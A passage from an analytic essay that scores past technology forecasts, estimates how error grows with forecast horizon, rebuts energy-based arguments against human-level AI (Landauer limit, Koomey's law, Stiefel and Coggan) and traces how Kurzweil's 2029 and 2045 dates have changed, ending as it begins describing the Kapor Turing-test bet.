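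The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Kahn and Wiener's results resemble Kurzweil's for 2009. In both sets, a little under half the forecasts were right, those about computing and communication did best, and the forecasters were far too confident. Kahn and Wiener did about as well over 33 years as Kurzweil did over ten, although the scoring methods differ.

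The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided most of the problems on Muehlhauser's list by asking precise questions with fixed answers and having people give probabilities. In his first project, experts' accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead, although Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than is commonly claimed. In a later project, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year ahead, while the best forecasters were roughly as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead. Most of these questions were about politics and economics, where there is often no steady trend to extend, so the results may understate how well people can forecast the price of computing, and they are weak evidence about how well people can forecast the arrival of AI.

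### Science fiction writers and futurists

In 2022 two more assessments of past forecasts reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI and were not famous for having been right. Choosing people known for successful predictions would have made forecasting look easy.

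Arb did the work in about eight weeks. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) concluded that the writers had done about as well as you would expect of a thoughtful person attempting something difficult. He thought current forecasts of transformative AI were probably better supported than theirs, and would deserve far more attention even if they were only as good.

Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this incorrect, although the first person flew in space in 1961. The verdict makes sense only if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people.

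The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group, mostly professional futurists. In *Futurist predictions*, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and found John Naisbitt too vague to score, although he thought Naisbitt had a better general picture than most. He attributed Kaku's failures partly to treating computers, biotechnology and anything "quantum" as a cure for every problem and assuming exponential progress in all of them. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concluded that the record is quite bad and counts against present attempts to forecast decades ahead.

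Karnofsky and Luu studied different forecasters and judged them by different standards. Karnofsky asks whether long-range forecasts deserve any attention, and a modest success rate is enough for that. Someone who plans around a particular year needs a much higher one. None of these scorings shows how wide the range around a date like 2045 should be.

### How errors grow with distance

For technologies with a record of prices, there is a way to calculate that range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. They modeled the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

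y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so errors accumulate. For example, if a factory fire keeps prices high for a year, the later decline in the model starts from the higher price.

A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes can estimate μ by averaging them, and then extend the line τ years ahead. The expected squared error is roughly

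K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, and it grows with the square of the forecast horizon because a small error in the slope takes the forecast further off every year. A longer record reduces only the second term. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the error in the slope matters more than the shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each point in the past, up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes. They then compared 6,391 forecasts with what happened. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to existing data, which von Foerster's population formula had done successfully long before its predicted date came and went. The errors grew with distance as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as the formula predicted because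 good and bad years tend to come in runs.

To correct for this, they added a parameter θ, which measures how far one year's shock carries over into the next. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well. The expected squared error then becomes

K² × A ÷ (1 + θ²), with A = −2θ + [1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²] × (τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this formula to a technology as noisy as the transistor (K = 0.24). The figures are typical errors (one standard deviation), so about one forecast in three would have a larger error. The formula is less exact for records shorter than about 30 years.

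| Yearly changes on record | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 40 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 times too high or low | 12 times | 96 times |
| 20 | 3.5 times | 8 times | 36 times |
| 37 | 3 times | 6 times | 20 times |

### A 40-year forecast with error bars

Kurzweil published his date of 2045 in 2005, forty years in advance. Suppose a forecaster that year had used past transistor prices to predict when computing would reach some price, and had also arrived at 2045. Farmer and Lafond's data contain 38 years of transistor prices, which give 37 yearly changes. The logarithm of the price falls by an average of 0.50 a year, so the price halves about every 17 months. That is close to Kurzweil's recent estimate that price-performance doubles every 16 months.

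The central forecast is that the cost falls by a factor of about 500 million over 40 years. The standard deviation is 2.99 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 20, so the 95 percent range for the fall is from 1.2-million-fold to 190-billion-fold.

The dates are much less uncertain than the prices, because when prices fall quickly, even a large shortfall is made up in a few years. The cost has a two-in-three chance of reaching the target between about 2040 and 2052, and a 95 percent chance of reaching it between about 2035 and 2060, which is fairly good for a forecast made forty years ahead. The range extends further on the late side because the uncertainty keeps growing over time.

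It is also probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond did not test forecasts beyond 20 years, and in the longer forecasts they did test, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Switching to Wright's law, another standard method, would not help much. It relates falling costs to the number of units made instead of to time, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that its errors are usually in the same direction as those of the time-based method and similar in size.

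The calculation also assumes a constant average rate of improvement, whereas Kurzweil assumed acceleration. In his favor, Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less. But at a constant 16 months per doubling, his date moves to 2071, well outside the range, so the assumption about acceleration affects the date more than all the random variation in the model.

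The range also covers only the price of hardware. There is no set of earlier cases like those 53 for testing guesses about how much computing a mind needs or when its software will be ready.

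## Energy as an argument against the singularity, 1999 to 2023

A forecast of hardware prices leaves out the electricity that computers need. Since 1999, several writers have argued that electricity will run short before the singularity, or that machines use it too inefficiently to rival brains.

### Half the grid for computers

On May 31, 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. By their count, the Internet already used 8 percent of US electricity, and all computers and chips used 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the US electric grid would be "powering the digital-Internet economy within the next decade". They did not mention a singularity, but later critics of the singularity reasoned in much the same way, expecting computer use to grow faster than computers' efficiency.

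*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints Huber and Mills's calculation and the angry letters that followed. The calculation starts from a PC and accessories that draw 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week. Huber and Mills put this at 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although it comes to 624. They then added two or three pieces of network equipment for every PC and arrived at 290 billion kilowatt-hours for the whole Internet.

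A real PC with a 17-inch monitor drew 135 watts, according to Berkeley Lab (2001). Researchers at this US national laboratory assessed office and network equipment type by type and found that it used 74 terawatt-hours in 1999, or about 2 percent of US electricity. Including telephone switching and the manufacture of chips and computers raised the share to 3 percent. An earlier memo from the laboratory, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), applied Mills's method with realistic inputs and got an eighth of his total for the Internet. Mills pointed to a 1995 federal survey, which he said put computers in commercial buildings at 4 percent of the national electricity supply, double the laboratory's later 2 percent figure but less than a third of 13 percent.

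The forecast did even worse than the starting figure. By 2010 data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity, according to a presentation from NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. This leaves out PCs and phones, but they could not have brought the total anywhere near half. (The surge in demand from AI data centers came much later.)

By the article's own numbers, computing could grow enormously before electricity use grew much. Huber and Mills expected the best chips to go from 21 million transistors at 400 megahertz to 1.4 billion at 1,800 megahertz in about a decade, while their power rose from 90 to 175 watts. That is 300 times the capacity, measured as transistors times clock speed, for less than twice the power. Amory Lovins, an energy analyst, told Forbes at the time that companies would keep making chips more efficient, partly to keep them from melting. Koomey,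 Berard and colleagues (2011) point out in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that people also switched from desktops to laptops, which draw a third to a fifth as much power.

### The Landauer limit

Efficiency can't improve forever if computers keep working the way they do now. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat and calculated the minimum amount.

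Suppose a memory cell holds a bit that could be 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Physicists measure the number of possible states, W, by the entropy

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

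Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Takahashi (2023) estimates in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch one transistor, some 3,500 times the limit.

Takahashi estimates that a floating-point operation on numbers with N bits of precision erases between N and N log N bits. With ten bits of precision, that is 10 to 33 erasures, and the thermodynamic minimum is at most about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. He writes 10⁻¹⁸, which looks about ten times too high for his assumptions. A machine that reached this minimum of 10⁻¹⁹ joules could do Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second on a thousandth of a watt. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so thermodynamics easily permits a machine as efficient as a brain, even one that erases bits as freely as today's chips do.

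### Koomey's law and its slowdown

How soon computers could reach the limit depends on how fast their energy efficiency improves. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues calculated the efficiency of computers going back to ENIAC in 1946 by dividing the number of computations each could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now known as Koomey's law.

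| Machines | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| mostly vacuum tubes | 1946–1958 | 1.35 years |
| personal computers | 1975–2009 | 1.52 years |
| all | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years |
| all, at peak output | after 2000 | 2.6 years |

The law held for so long because the changes that made computers faster also made them more efficient. Smaller transistors switch faster and move fewer electrons. Engineers also had to reduce the power each transistor used, because chips with ever more transistors would otherwise overheat. By 2000, efficiency had improved more than ten billionfold since the mid-1940s, according to Electronic Design.

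The last row of the table comes from a later check by Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. Looking at the years after 2000 separately, he found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years, and new data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend. He attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling. Until about 2000, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a denser chip drew no more power per square millimeter. But at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off, so the voltage more or less stopped falling.

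The slowdown cuts the efficiency gain over ten years from 83-fold to 14-fold. Koomey argues that peak efficiency matters little for most devices, because they sit idle nearly all the time, and that efficiency in typical use kept improving faster. AI doesn't benefit from this, because the owners of expensive AI chips try to keep them busy.

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could become 10¹¹ times more efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculate that efficiency had improved by a factor of 40,000 by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million, or about 21 doublings. Computers would reach Feynman's limit by 2042 at the old pace, and by 2064 at the newer pace of 2.6 years per doubling. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg also assumes the old pace and gets a similar date, with efficiency reaching the Landauer limit around 2048. At the newer pace, his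 date moves to about 2070.

These dates are rough because they depend on how many bits an operation erases, but they all fall well after 2029. The Landauer limit can't delay human-level AI, though it could restrict growth afterwards.

### Reversible computing

The limit applies only to erasing information, which a computer does not strictly have to do. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations, so the gate has destroyed information. A Toffoli gate does the same job but keeps both inputs, and flips a third bit only if both are 1. Applying it a second time restores the original bits. A reversible computer made of such gates can run a calculation forward, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backward to restore its memory to its initial state without erasing information.

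Saving the energy also requires circuits that return most of the charge they use, which they can do only by moving it slowly. Making each step take ten times as long cuts the loss roughly tenfold, but you then need ten times as many circuits to do the same work per second. Reversible computing is attractive only where electricity is expensive compared with chips. Sandberg adds that errors still occur, and correcting them means erasing the wrong bits. New memory also needs clearing before its first use.

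Engineers have put little of reversible computing into practice so far. In 2025 the British company Vaire Computing was working on prototype chips, according to Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI's looming energy crisis*. Kurzweil recommends the technology to meet AI's energy needs, but the futurist Thomas Frey quotes him admitting on a podcast that "we haven't actually experimented with that".

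### Kurzweil's answer to the energy problem

Kurzweil had been counting on reversible computing since 2005. His book from that year has a section called "Powering the Singularity", which a blogger copied out in *Ray Kurzweil on future energy* (2005). In that section, he expects computers to become reversible over the next several decades, cutting their energy needs by as much as a factor of a billion. Shrinking their parts to a tenth of the size in each dimension would cut energy needs by another factor of a thousand. He thought the combined trillionfold improvement would largely offset the growth in computing.

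His schedule did need something like this. He expected the price-performance of computing to improve by a factor of 10 million to 100 million by 2030. Over those 25 years, computers would become about 60,000 times more energy-efficient if Koomey's law continued at its old pace, and about 800 times at the slower pace. If people had kept spending the same amount on computers and prices had fallen as he expected, the electricity those computers used would have risen at least 160-fold, and possibly 100,000-fold. That increase didn't happen because prices fell more slowly than he forecast and most computers still spent much of their time idle.

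Kurzweil expected solar power to supply the energy. He put world energy use at 14 trillion watts (terawatts) in 2005 and expected it to reach 30 terawatts by 2030. About 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaches the Earth, so solar panels would have to convert only 0.03 percent of it to meet that demand. This is physically possible, and panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would cover roughly 765,000 square kilometers, a little less than the area of Turkey.

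Kurzweil based his timetable for solar energy on the law of accelerating returns. In February 2008 he said that solar energy use was doubling every two years, which makes a thousandfold increase in 20 years, and that at this rate "we'll meet 100 percent of our energy needs." Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say* reports the forecast, which points to 2028. In a later interview, covered in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the eight remaining doublings would take 16 years. In 2016 he said that solar had 2 percent of the market and needed another 12 years to meet all energy needs, which again gives 2028. Fortune (2016) pointed out that six doublings from 2 percent would give solar 128 percent of the market.

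Kurzweil's forecast has two years left and is far from being met. If solar's share had doubled every two years from 2 percent in 2016, it would have reached 45 percent by 2025. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports that solar plants generated 2,778 of the 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity produced that year, so their share was just under 9 percent. Electricity is also only part of the energy people use. Solar output averaged 0.32 terawatts over the year, about 1 percent of the 30 terawatts that Kurzweil expected the world to need.

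Kurzweil was right that solar would grow exponentially, but he got the doubling time wrong. Solar output has grown slightly more than tenfold since 2015 (Flin, 2026, *Ember reports solar growth halts fossil electricity growth globally in 2025*), which means it has doubled about every three years. At that pace, solar would match today's total electricity generation around 2036 and reach 30 terawatts around 2045. Even that is probably optimistic, because solar becomes harder to add as its share rises and more of the remaining demand comes at night. Still, this growth is impressive for a source that Kurzweil's critics could once dismiss as negligible. In 2025, solar did much to help renewables overtake coal for the first time in a century (Ember, 2026, *Global Electricity Review 2026*).

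The missed solar date counts against Kurzweil's claim that energy would become an information technology and improve on the same schedule as computing. It does not directly weaken his forecasts for 2029 and 2045, because computers run equally well on electricity from gas or nuclear plants.

### Lahoz-Beltra and the Internet's electricity

The Spanish biomathematician Rafael Lahoz-Beltra concluded that the singularity was out of reach with the technology of the time because there would not be enough electricity. His paper, *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014), treats the Internet as the "noosphere", an old name for the layer of human thought that surrounds the planet. By his figures, the Internet and other information technology used 2 percent of the world's electricity in 2013, equal to the output of 30 nuclear power plants. He calculated that this share would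 reach 66 percent in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity, and 100 percent by about 2062.

The paper describes an exponential model, but its energy figures lie on a straight line. The Internet's share of the world's electricity rises by two percentage points a year, from 2 percent in 2013 to 66 percent in 2045 and 100 percent in 2062. Yet the data stored on the Internet were supposed to double every two years. If energy use had doubled at the same rate, the Internet would have needed all the world's electricity by 2024.

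Even the data's growth rate is inconsistent. The data doubles every two years according to the text, but the amount given for 2045 fits a doubling every year, and the code in the appendix multiplies the data by about 7.4 every year.

The model leaves out improvements in energy efficiency. The table keeps Lahoz-Beltra's starting share and the two-year doubling of data, and holds the world's electricity supply constant, as he did. The last column assumes that the energy needed to handle a given amount of data halves every 2.6 years, a rate borrowed from Koomey's slower one for computation.

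| Year | Lahoz-Beltra's line | No efficiency gains | Efficiency doubles every 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2020 | 16% | 23% | 3.5% |
| 2024 | 24% | 91% | 5% |
| 2045 | 66% | over 100% | 26% |
| 2062 | 100% | over 100% | 100% |

The last column reaches 100 percent in the same year as Lahoz-Beltra's line, but only by coincidence. The match doesn't support his forecast, because small changes in the assumptions move the date a lot. If efficiency also doubled every two years, the share would stay at 2 percent. If the electricity supply grew by 2.8 percent a year, as it did in 2025, the date would move from 2062 to about 2088. So far the share has barely risen. Lahoz-Beltra's line requires 28 percent in 2026, while Frey estimates that data centers use roughly 2 percent of the world's electricity. Frey's figure leaves out some of the equipment that Lahoz-Beltra counts,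 but far too little to explain the difference.

Lahoz-Beltra did not rule out a singularity. He suggested an Internet that grows and shrinks with the power supply, as fox populations do with the supply of rabbits, and computers that store their data in DNA. But ordinary chips have improved enough to avoid the crisis he expected by now.

### Krauss's 120 years

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss made a simpler argument. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts with the technology of the day, within a factor of two of the power all of humanity used. The brain needs about 10 watts, so computers would have to become about 10¹² times more efficient, which takes 40 doublings. Krauss assumed that efficiency would double every three years, so computers would match the brain's efficiency after 120 years, in 2135.

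In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg quotes the passage and objects that efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait for 40 doublings to 63 years. Krauss was closer to the truth on this point, because the doublings would take 104 years at the rate Koomey found for the years after 2000.

Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts is much harder to defend. Sandberg estimates that an average computer then used 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 10²² on the more efficient graphics chips of the time. Even at the Landauer limit, a brain running on 10 watts at body temperature could erase only about 3 × 10²¹ bits per second. The figure therefore makes sense only if nerve cells operate close to that limit, and nobody has found any sign that they do.

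Most other estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the energy a nerve signal uses to jump from one gap in a fiber's insulation to the next, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. This gives 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second, which he thought was roughly the number of signals that pass between neurons. Kurzweil's estimate is 10¹⁶, and the median of the estimates AI Impacts collected is 10¹⁸.

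Chips have also improved. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts. That is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, and newer chips do better. At about 10¹² operations per joule, matching a brain of 10¹⁶ operations per second would take 10 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's 10 watts. The gap was once a factor of 10¹². Closing the rest would take ten more doublings of efficiency, or 26 years at the slower pace.

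But the ten doublings in Krauss's calculation give the date when a machine mind would use as little power as a brain, which has little to do with when someone can build one. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 10-kilowatt machine costs a dollar an hour, less than almost any skilled worker earns. Machines have beaten people despite a much larger gap in energy use. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, estimates that AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go, used about 50,000 times as much energy as he did in a two-hour game.

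Sandberg's deeper objection is that people and machines don't need the same amount of computing for the same task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time, because the brain evolved for other purposes. The brain is proof that a mind can run on as little energy as it uses, but that figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for other designs.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

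The most alarming figure comes from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

E = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power of one human brain, 12 watts. The factor f says how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, and they set it at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of people the machine has to match, and they choose all eight billion, because humanity's achievements come from groups. The last factor, s, is the margin of superiority. They set it at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is

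12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts

Stiefel and Coggan estimate that a machine able to outdo all of humanity would need about 2 percent of the sun's total power output. A machine that had to outdo only one person would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. They conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future unless engineers find a radically different kind of computer.

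Nearly all of this comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan calculated from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, down to the molecules in its cells. The project's supercomputer took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons, and drew 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. They divided that by the brain's 12 watts and multiplied the result by 30,000, because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time.

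The paper divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10⁸, which is four times the correct result of 2.25 × 10⁸. With the correct figure, f falls to about 6.8 × 10¹² and the final answer to 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts. The paper's own estimate of the energy for one second of simulated human thought, 7.7 × 10¹³ joules, also leads to the lower value.

A factor of four hardly matters in a number this large. The choice of simulation matters much more, because this one imitates the brain's chemistry, and thinking may need only a tiny part of that computation. Blue Brain used about 4 × 10¹² operations per neuron for every second of brain time. Sandberg notes that the standard model of how a neuron's electrical signal forms needs 1.2 million, and that a simplified model with similar behavior needs only 13,000. For 10¹¹ neurons, those two models would need about 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁵ operations per second.

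The comparison is a poor measure of intelligence because each system uses energy inefficiently when it has to imitate the other in detail. In the other direction, a person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses about 120 joules of brain energy, while an AI chip uses about a trillionth of a joule. By that test, the chip is a hundred trillion times more efficient than the brain.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated part of this objection. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it would have to do the same amount of computation. They also argue that leaving out biological detail would save only a factor of about a thousand. They offer no measurement for either claim. They estimate that even with this saving, a mind three times as capable as one person would need nearly a terawatt, which is most of the generating capacity of the United States.

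The next table repeats the calculation, assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Frontier, which Stiefel and Coggan mention as the fastest supercomputer of its day, performed 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. The AI chip performs 10¹² operations per joule. All rows keep the threefold margin of superiority.

| Assumptions | One mind | Eight billion minds |
|---|---|---|
| as published | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
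| with the division corrected | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| brain of 10¹⁶, Frontier | 370 kW | 3,000 TW |
| brain of 10¹⁶, AI chip | 30 kW | 240 TW |
| brain of 10¹⁵, AI chip | 3 kW | 24 TW |

Energy would not be an obstacle to running one such mind. It would need 3 to 30 kilowatts, where 3 kilowatts would run an electric kettle and 30 would supply a couple of dozen American homes. A million such minds would need 3 to 30 gigawatts, which is a lot to build but at most a few percent of US generating capacity. These figures leave out the energy used to train the AI, and cooling and idle time could raise them several times over, but not by factors of billions.

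The objection holds for eight billion minds. The world's power plants generated an average of 3.6 terawatts in 2025. Even the most favorable row of the table implies a demand more than six times that, and the row above it implies 66 times. Better chips would reduce this demand, but Stiefel and Coggan were right that a machine civilization as large as ours could not run on today's hardware and grid. That limits growth after human-level AI, not its arrival. It is also doubtful that a superintelligence would have to match all eight billion people at once, since most human thought goes into running individual lives and very little into research.

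### Winfield on evolving an AI

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, asked how much energy it would take to produce human-level AI by artificial evolution, in which a computer breeds populations of simulated creatures and keeps the best. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if artificial evolution produced an AI, improving the process would soon produce a better one.

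In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Winfield estimated the energy natural evolution used to produce humans. For each of seven ancestors, from single cells to early hominids, he multiplied the energy an individual used by guesses at the population size and the number of generations. The total is about 8,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or 15 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate. This is a minimum because it leaves out every species our ancestors ate or competed with. The maximum is all the energy living things have ever captured from sunlight, 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules, so the range is too wide to narrow down the true figure much.

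Winfield later estimated how much energy artificial evolution would need. He calculated that simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as ours would take 0.1 exajoules, then multiplied by a million to account for all the individuals, generations, species and failed attempts. The total was 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of human energy use.

Winfield's estimate of 0.1 exajoules is much higher than his starting figures imply. A desktop computer used 9 million joules over 100,000 trials, or 90 joules each, to evolve a robot controller about as complex as a roundworm's nervous system. Winfield thought a human-level creature might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy, which gives at most 0.0001 exajoules. He raised the figure another thousandfold or more because complex creatures take longer to test, but he did not calculate how much longer.

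A current chip reduces the energy needed much further. Running a brain of 10¹⁶ operations per second for twenty years, long enough to raise a child, takes about 6 × 10¹² joules at 10¹² operations per joule. A million such childhoods would use 6 exajoules, around 1 percent of the world's energy use in 2010. The factor of a million may well be far too small, since Winfield's roundworm robot already needed 100,000 trials, so he could still be right that evolving a mind from scratch would take a prohibitive amount of energy. But developers don't build AI this way. They train neural networks by calculating how to adjust each of billions of numbers, which gets far more out of every trial than evolution does by only selecting the creatures that did best.

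## Kurzweil's dates since 2005 and the hardware record

Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. But he now expects less to have happened by 2045, and he explains differently how he arrived at 2029.

### Reports of a revised date

In March 2017 Kurzweil said at the South by Southwest festival in Texas that computers would have human-level intelligence by 2029. The Independent's *The singularity* (2017) reported this as a forecast that the singularity would happen in 2029. Kurzweil emailed Inverse, which had also covered the talk, to explain that 2029 was his date for an AI to pass the Turing test and 2045 his date for the singularity. Inverse then added a note that Kurzweil was "changing it from 2029 to 2045", which made his correction look like a new forecast.

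In 2024, NAB Amplify, a site for broadcasters, also wrote that Kurzweil had "revised his timeline", but the same article quotes him saying that he had gone from optimist to pessimist "without changing my prediction at all".

Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level AI around 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus fell from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029, Kurzweil's own date, by May 2022, and at one point reached 2026. Kurzweil has also allowed for an earlier date. In June 2024 he kept to 2029 in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) but added that human-level AI "probably will happen sooner than that". In a January 2026 interview on the Moonshots podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he thought people might be convinced of human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 and that everyone would accept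 it by 2029.

His test for human-level AI has become harder. In the 2017 email, he said an AI that passed the Turing test had "therefore" reached human level. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, by January 2026 he thought the test only showed that a machine matched an ordinary person, and he wanted expertise in thousands of fields. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports a similar standard, an AI that matches an expert in every field at once. He had always expected a machine that passed the test to have such expertise, but now he requires it. This means he could win his bet with Kapor even if the AI doesn't meet his current definition.

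Kurzweil does revise dates on other subjects. For years he expected solar power to meet all energy needs by 2028. In the Science Friday interview, he said that solar and wind together were doubling every four years and would meet those needs in about ten years, which means around 2034.

### From a billionfold to a thousandfold

Kurzweil has lowered the gain in intelligence he expects. In 2017 he still wrote of "a billion fold", but on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 he put it at many millions.

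| Year | Statement | Human-level AI | Singularity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | 2029 | 2045 | billionfold |
| 2017 | email to Inverse | 2029 | 2045 | billionfold |
| 2022 | Fridman's podcast | 2029 | 2045 | many millions |
| 2024 | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | 2029 | around 2045 | many millions |
| 2026 | Moonshots podcast | 2029 | 2045 | at least a thousandfold |

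In 2005 the billionfold figure compared a year's output of computers with all human brains, while the later figures describe how far people will extend their own minds. But the 2017 email also used the billionfold figure for people's intelligence, so this change in measure does not explain the drop since then.

On Kurzweil's 2005 schedule, lowering the threshold from a billion to a million would bring the singularity forward to about 2040. He kept 2045, so in effect he has accepted a delay.

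The thousandfold figure is harder to interpret. TeamDay quotes Kurzweil as saying that "the next 10 years will get us to my definition of singularity", which would mean 2036, yet both summaries of the interview still give 2045. He may have been speaking loosely. He had told Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money, and ten yearly doublings make a factor of 1,024. At 16 months per doubling, the same gain would take until 2039.

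In his 2024 book, he expects the artificial part of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when brains connect to the cloud in the 2030s, and he expects a gain of many millions of times by 2045. But these are multiples of intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. In 2005 he gave readers a figure they could check, 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 by the early 2030s. Letters from Prometheus found no quantified projection of price-performance in the 2024 book to replace it.

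### A trillion calculations per second

Kurzweil now explains the 2029 date with a figure that does not match his earlier books. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI* (2024), he said of his 1999 forecast, "I figured we'd need about a trillion calculations per second to do AGI." Journalists have repeated this explanation, including Orf (2026) in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article reprinted in a Croatian newspaper.

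In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, according to the list *Computer performance by orders of magnitude*, and in 2005 he used 10¹⁶. A trillion is 10,000 to 20,000 times less, and it can't have been the threshold for a whole machine because the fastest supercomputer was already past it in 1999.

He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar. The chart he shows when he gives the figure plots what he calls "the power of computers per dollar" in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. At that rate, a machine with 10¹⁶ calculations per second would cost $10,000, which is a sensible threshold.

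The hardware trend still doesn't lead to Kurzweil's date of 2029. In the TED talk, he put a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar on this chart. One more doubling, at 16 months per doubling, gives a trillion in 2025. Starting instead from the last point on the book's chart, a Google computer at 130 billion in 2023, reaching a trillion takes three doublings, which gives 2027. At the pace he assumed in 1999, computers would have passed a trillion around 2017. His older reasoning, which put brain-scale hardware around 2020 and allowed about ten more years for software, explains 2029 much better.

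### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil made the first bet on the Long Now Foundation's site for long-term predictions. In *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than a short chat. Three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the people, even by reputation. All four candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

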